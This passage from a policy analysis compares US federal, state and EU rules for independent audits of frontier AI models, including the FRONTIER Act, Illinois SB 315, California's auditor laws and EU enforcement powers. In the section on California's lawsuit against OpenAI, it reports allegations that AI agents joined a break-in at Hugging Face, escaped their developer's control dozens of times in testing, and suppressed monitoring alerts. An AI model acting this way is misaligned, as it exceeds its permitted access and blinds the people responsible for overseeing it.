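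2. By March 15, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommendations.
3. By March 22, if the developer used its full two weeks, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report, and send the redacted copy to the US attorney general and to any state attorneys general who have asked for such reports.

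The developer could release the model on March 20 as planned, two days before the IVO's opinion was due, because the bill doesn't make release depend on that opinion. It also doesn't require an IVO to examine each model before release. A large developer would need a current registration with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model, but the registration covers details such as the developer's address and owners, not the model's safety.

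This procedure would still improve on current practice, because the developer couldn't keep the result from the government and would have to answer it in writing. The public record had no such answer for most of the findings in the Belfer Center study. Hospitals would benefit less than the government, because they might hear nothing until March 31 and the developer could redact details to protect cybersecurity.

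### Whether the developer must fix the problem

Some of the bill's wording suggests a duty to fix problems. The developer must describe its actions "to implement" the recommendations, which seems to imply that it will implement them. Another passage refers to "corrective action obligations", and the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." But the last phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it may refer only to their own shortcomings.

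The more natural reading is that a developer may refuse an IVO's recommendations. When a model proves unsafe, an IVO can keep its license by showing that it found the problem, that it recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's "failure to implement" the fix was to blame. The sponsors therefore foresaw that developers might ignore recommendations, and they protected the IVO but set no penalty for the developer.

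The Act would put indirect pressure on a developer by requiring it to follow its own safety framework. If the developer had promised in that framework not to release a model that wrote attack code more than 5 percent of the time, the March 20 release would break the law. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could seek a court order and a fine of up to $1 million a day. For a company with billions in revenue, a month of fines, at most about $30 million, could cost less than a month's delay, so the court order would be the greater threat.

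This pressure depends on what the company has promised. If its framework sets no limit on attack code, the attorney general would have nothing to enforce. The developer could also loosen its framework in February and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks and could probably require each one to include conditions for release. That may be the easiest way to make fixes mandatory without amending the bill, though it would depend on one official being willing to add the requirement.

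If the developer promises to install a filter, the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check whether it did. An IVO that finds the filter was never installed must report this within seven days, and the developer then has another seven days to describe what it will do. A developer that lied in its report to the Under Secretary could be fined, but one that openly refused to install the filter would have broken no clear rule in this part of the bill.

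### Emergency orders and shutdowns

If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Each order must describe any repair that would remove the danger. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

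The bill comes close to what Bogen wants in these cases, because a developer under such an order has to repair the model or keep it out of use. But the Secretary may decline to act, as the FAA did when it kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash. The IVO might also judge the hospital problem serious but not imminent, in which case it would not have to refer the matter. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would protect developers from improvised orders but leave the decision with one cabinet member.

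Representative Ted Lieu's AI shutdown bill is another way to give findings force. A shutdown power can apply to a model already in use, which matters when a danger appears only after release. How much this power would add to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders depends on whether an outside finding can trigger it and whether an official must then act. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but once it has published the model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies other people run.

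### The effect on state law

The bill would bar states and cities from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. New York City's hiring law would remain in force because it regulates employers and concerns discrimination.

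Supporters can argue that catastrophic risks cross state lines and that one set of audits is better than several overlapping ones. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

The timing is harder to defend, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks and arrange their first audits. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed one that could take on a client. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a license. If the Under Secretary never licensed anyone, no developer would have to hire an IVO, but the state laws would remain blocked.

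The ban also applies to developers of any size, so a company below the federal thresholds could escape both state and federal auditing rules. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). H.R. 9925 has no such time limit. Tying the ban to the date the first IVO starts work would close most of the gap.

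### The industry's standards body

On July 14, nine days before the bill was introduced, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a different design, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees US brokerage firms under SEC supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of release in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

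The comparison with FINRA depends on that last step. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A standards body that developers are free to leave can't make a comparable threat.

The plan has since moved away from government. In September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and said Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight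 and hoped to launch by early 2027.

They had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李's (2026) article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

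The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also define how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave testing to others, such as the government's CAISI.

| | FRONTIER Act | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
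|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | No rule on who pays IVOs | Not settled; FINRA's money comes from industry | Not announced |
| **Membership** | Compulsory above the thresholds | Voluntary, later compulsory for US release | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside at first |
| **Access** | Legal right to staff, systems and records, including for internal models | Models submitted up to 30 days before release | Undecided |
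| **Power to sanction** | Fines for breaking the rules; emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |

Hassabis's design has one advantage over the bill. If passing the tests became a condition of release, a developer that failed would have to fix its model or give up the US market. But thirty days is short for difficult tests, and a check just before release would miss dangers from models a company uses only internally.

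The Standards Authority could still be useful without such power. Accredited auditors and common test methods would supply the measurement standards that Bogen calls for, and Congress could later require developers to use them. The Authority could also start sooner than a federal agency. But Stan notes that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient, and some people in the industry worry that the founders will write rules that keep out competitors, especially open-source developers. CDT has also warned of such regulatory moats.

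The standards body's leaders could also have conflicts of interest. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, METR's founder, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their lists. If Barnes took the role while still running METR, which assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, she would be advising a body that those companies created and that accredits assessors.

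Nguyen and colleagues propose funding the standards entirely from outside the industry. AI companies would pay only for shared testing tools, and multiyear agreements would guarantee their money and access to their models, so that a company couldn't withdraw either after a bad result. Nguyen and colleagues would have public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations, and they give as examples the research organization RAND and CDT, where Bogen works.

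### The case for licensed private verifiers

Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal plan yet for independent verification. It argues that AI models' capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, and it favors a competitive market of verifiers. In principle, competition would give verifiers a reason to develop better tests, and they could hire specialists more quickly than a government agency can.

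King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill's flexibility. Congress would not have to write technical standards into a law that might be out of date within a year. An IVO could change its methods as models changed, and would risk its license if it didn't. Franklin, one of the sponsors, argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would spare startups by focusing on a handful of companies.

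OpenAI's endorsement shows that at least one leading developer can accept mandatory outside assessment. It is weaker evidence that the assessments would be demanding, because OpenAI would also benefit from the bill, which would replace several state laws with one federal system and let the company choose its own IVO.

That choice invites auditor shopping, in which developers look for the most lenient assessor. The bill does require every IVO to have a license, and a developer can't hide a bad report by firing the IVO, because the Under Secretary already has a copy. But these safeguards help more when an IVO has reported a problem than when it hasn't looked hard enough to find one. The risk of losing certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. The Under Secretary could use the bill's conflict-of-interest rules to restrict payments, but having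 the government assign IVOs would probably require amending the bill.

Skeptics can also cite the poor record of private auditors, including Arthur Andersen at Enron. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This resembles Gujarat's repeat checks, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any. The threat of revocation is also limited because catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong. If a disaster did happen, the bill would protect the IVO from nearly all lawsuits, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. That protection may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it removes a financial reason to be strict.

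Replacing private verifiers with a government agency would not solve the measurement problem. Nguyen and colleagues write that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. They recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, and saying openly that early results deserve only provisional confidence. They also observe, much as Bogen does, that no wider system exists to turn findings into changes in how companies release their models.

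### The bill after the November elections

LegiScan's record from early September shows no action on H.R. 9925 after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

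The House appears not to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since the November elections. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. They could then add a duty to fix problems and a rule on who pays the IVOs. Until Congress acts, the state laws that the bill would override remain law.

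## Audit laws in Illinois and California and enforcement in the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 requires more outside scrutiny than any other state law that the FRONTIER Act would override. It is the first law in the United States to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. California has passed two laws on AI auditors but doesn't yet make any developer hire one. The European Union's requirement for outside evaluation has wide exceptions, but the European Commission can make a developer fix a model or take it off the market.

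### The Illinois audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York's RAISE Act has much the same core requirements but does not require an audit.

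The audit applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law generally doesn't cover businesses that only use AI. It also doesn't cover most harms to individuals, because it concerns catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly's bill text defines with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage as the FRONTIER Act.

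Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company assesses catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, who approves a release, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig dates the framework duty from January 1, 2028. The audits also start in 2028.

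The developer hires the auditor, who must be independent of it. According to MS Law Group, the auditor evaluates whether the developer complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The developer publishes a summary of the audit and gives regulators a redacted version. The state's emergency management agency runs the reporting system in consultation with the attorney general. The law exempts some of the information from public records requests, so a journalist may be unable to get more than the summary.

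Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and private citizens can't sue under it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company the law covers, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

Developers had some influence on the final text. Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station, reported that late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information responded to concerns from Anthropic, among others. Clear rules on qualifications make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but unqualified auditor. The confidentiality rules may weaken the audit, depending on how much the companies redact.

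### How a developer could pass with a low bar

Cooley (2026), another law firm, says the Illinois law goes from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended. Each company still decides what its procedures are intended to do.

Suppose two developers run the invented hospital test. The first developer's framework allows a release if the model writes working attack code less than 20 percent of the time. Its model does so 12 percent of the time, and the developer releases it. The second developer promised a limit of 5 percent but releases a model that writes the code 6 percent of the time. The first developer passes its audit because it kept its promise. The second fails and could face a fine, although its model is half as likely to write the code.

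The auditor's duty to look for material gaps might catch some weak frameworks, such as one with no section on cybersecurity. But a lenient limit on attack code isn't obviously a gap, and an auditor who called a limit of 20 percent too high would need a standard to cite. PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy program had the same problem.

Supporters of the law can reply that it makes a published promise enforceable. Every year an outsider compares the internal test results with the promise, and the state can impose a fine. Without the law, the second developer would risk only embarrassment if it broke its limit. Publication also lets customers, journalists and competitors see the first developer's 20 percent limit, and they may ask why it is four times as high as another developer's.

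Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The watchdog had to argue mainly from what OpenAI had published. An auditor with access to internal records would have been better placed to determine whether OpenAI had complied.

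A weakness of this reply is that once breaking a promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers have a reason to make the promise vaguer or remove the number. The second developer could also loosen its limit before the release if it published the change, as it could under the FRONTIER Act. Enforceable promises therefore work best when someone other than the company sets a minimum standard, but the Illinois law lists the subjects a framework must cover without setting a maximum risk for any of them.

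### California's two auditor laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. The law doesn't require an audit.

Two bills on auditors moved through the California legislature separately until June 2026, when their sponsors, Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, announced that they would amend the bills to work together (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). The final votes on McNerney's bill, SB 813, were 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills on September 9.

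SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations to assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for auditors to apply, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The minimum set would have covered whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced set whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected the best emerging practice. Separate levels would help with the problem of low standards, because customers could distinguish a developer that had only complied with the law from one that had done much more.

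The two laws will help developers that want an independent assessment find a registered auditor, but they don't require developers to use one. The registry may still be valuable if California later makes audits compulsory, because the state will already have a list of auditors, rules on their independence and a way to receive complaints about bad ones. New York City, by contrast, required audits of hiring software before there was an established profession to perform them.

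### The proposal for a shutdown power

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and draft new AI safety plans. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the plans were to include a "kill switch", an idea from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Four outside experts advised on the resulting report, which Newsom released on November 18. One was Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI.

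The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

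According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That would make it a last resort, of little use against a moderate flaw that a developer preferred not to fix. The proposed baseline standards matter more for such flaws, because a developer that fell short of them would be breaking the law regardless of what it had promised in its own framework.

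Several recommendations concern the auditors' incentives. The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. State assignment would stop companies from choosing their auditors, as the Gujarat experiment did, but companies would apparently still pay them.

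The report suggests funding public computing resources through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. This could work against its other recommendations. If the surcharge were a percentage of the fee, a thorough audit would incur a larger surcharge than a superficial one.

None of this is law, but legislators can introduce new bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law." Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

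### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California can already seek changes through lawsuits, though this is slower. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and asked a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which long predate frontier models.

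The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

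OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court has not yet ruled on the case.

In the case over Facebook's housing ads, the binding fix came more than three years after the government's first charge. An AI developer might replace its models several times in three years, so a judge's order would need to govern the company's testing procedures to be of much use. Bonta's suit could also lead companies to publish fewer of their findings, because it cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models were harder to supervise.

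### Outside evaluators under the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, try to defeat their safeguards, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act does not require outsiders to do the evaluations.

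The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, and a company that doesn't has to show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

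Under that chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the code's risk assessment. A minor update whose hacking ability is no greater than its predecessor's could qualify.
2. The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

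The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on nearly identical models. But the company itself compares the models, and it may be wrong about a danger it hasn't thought to test for. The second is a sensible way to handle a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a company that would rather not find an evaluator a reason to offer a low fee or a short deadline.

Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release, and may not retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing the results if the evaluators follow certain rules. Independent researchers in the United States have asked for this sort of legal protection.

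The company sends a report on the model, including any external evaluators' reports, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. A company that used no external evaluators has to explain why. A signatory also promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. As in Illinois, the company sets the criteria for that judgment, but the AI Office can question them.

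### What the European Commission can order

Suppose the AI Office reads that outside evaluators got working attack code from a model 12 percent of the time, and the provider has called this acceptable. The AI Act lets the Commission respond in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
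3. If the evaluation gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request measures to reduce the risk. It may first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.
4. It can request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a risk, so an investigation doesn't have to begin with the provider's report.

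The Commission's "requests" under the act are in practice orders, because a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million. The same limit applies to a provider that withholds information or access. A provider can challenge a request before the EU's courts.

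The duties on providers began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. Its first steps would probably be hard to see, since it can ask for documents and hold talks without announcing them, while a fine or the withdrawal of a model would be much easier to notice.

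The powers also have a geographical limit. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop its developer from selling it in the United States, and might do little about unreleased models, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, running on the developer's own computers there.

### Who can order a change

| | Who sees an adverse finding | Who can order a change | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
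| **Illinois, from 2028** | Regulators, in redacted form; the public, in summary | No official has a stated power to do so | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| **California, current law** | No general duty to share audit results | A judge, if the state wins a lawsuit | $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| **California, as proposed** | Not settled | State officials, in an emergency | Not settled |
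| **European Union** | The AI Office, for companies that signed the code | The Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

LegiScan's summary of the Illinois law lists civil penalties but no power to order a repair or stop a release. An adverse audit may still lead to change, because a developer can avoid further fines by following its framework or by weakening the framework to match its conduct.

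Only the Commission can demand a repair without showing that the company broke its own promise or that an emergency exists. Of the systems in the table, the European one therefore comes closest to Bogen's demand for mandatory fixes. However, an outside evaluator's finding doesn't oblige the Commission to investigate, and an official who fears a dispute with a large American company could ignore the finding.

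### Cost, qualified auditors and conflicting rules

The $500 million revenue threshold removes much of the objection to the expense of compulsory audits and the fees Illinois will charge developers to run its system. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1 percent of the revenue of the smallest developer covered, and a startup below the threshold would pay nothing. Delay may be a bigger problem if engineers have to spend weeks answering an auditor's questions, but the Illinois audit is annual and doesn't hold up a particular release. The European threshold depends on computing power, so it can cover a company with a very capable model and little revenue.

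The shortage of auditors is a harder objection to answer. A few organizations do much of the outside testing of frontier models. If every large developer needed an auditor in the same year, some would probably hire people who didn't understand the systems. Illinois has allowed time for the profession to grow, and its audit requires a different mix of skills than searching for unknown dangers does. An accounting firm can check whether the right executive approved a release, or whether staff ran every test the framework requires, and bring in specialists to judge the tests themselves. The risk is that firms will check the procedures well but treat judging the tests as a formality.

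Companies also complain about conflicting rules. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as an addition to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A developer can write one framework for all three and meet the shortest deadline where they differ. California's proposal to cut its deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours would make reporting more burdensome, but wouldn't contradict the other states' rules.

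Illinois has also reduced the overlap with local and federal rules. It reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago probably couldn't adopt its own version of New York City's hiring law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must list any federal requirements on incident reporting, risk reduction and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, so that a developer can satisfy Illinois by complying with them. Congress has not yet passed an audit requirement for the state to list.

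A shutdown order could cause a more serious conflict than differing paperwork. Several leading developers are based in California, and a state order might cut off a model that hospitals in Illinois or Germany were using, even if regulators there considered it safe. California's legislature could limit the order to the dangerous function, or require the state to consult other governments when there is time.
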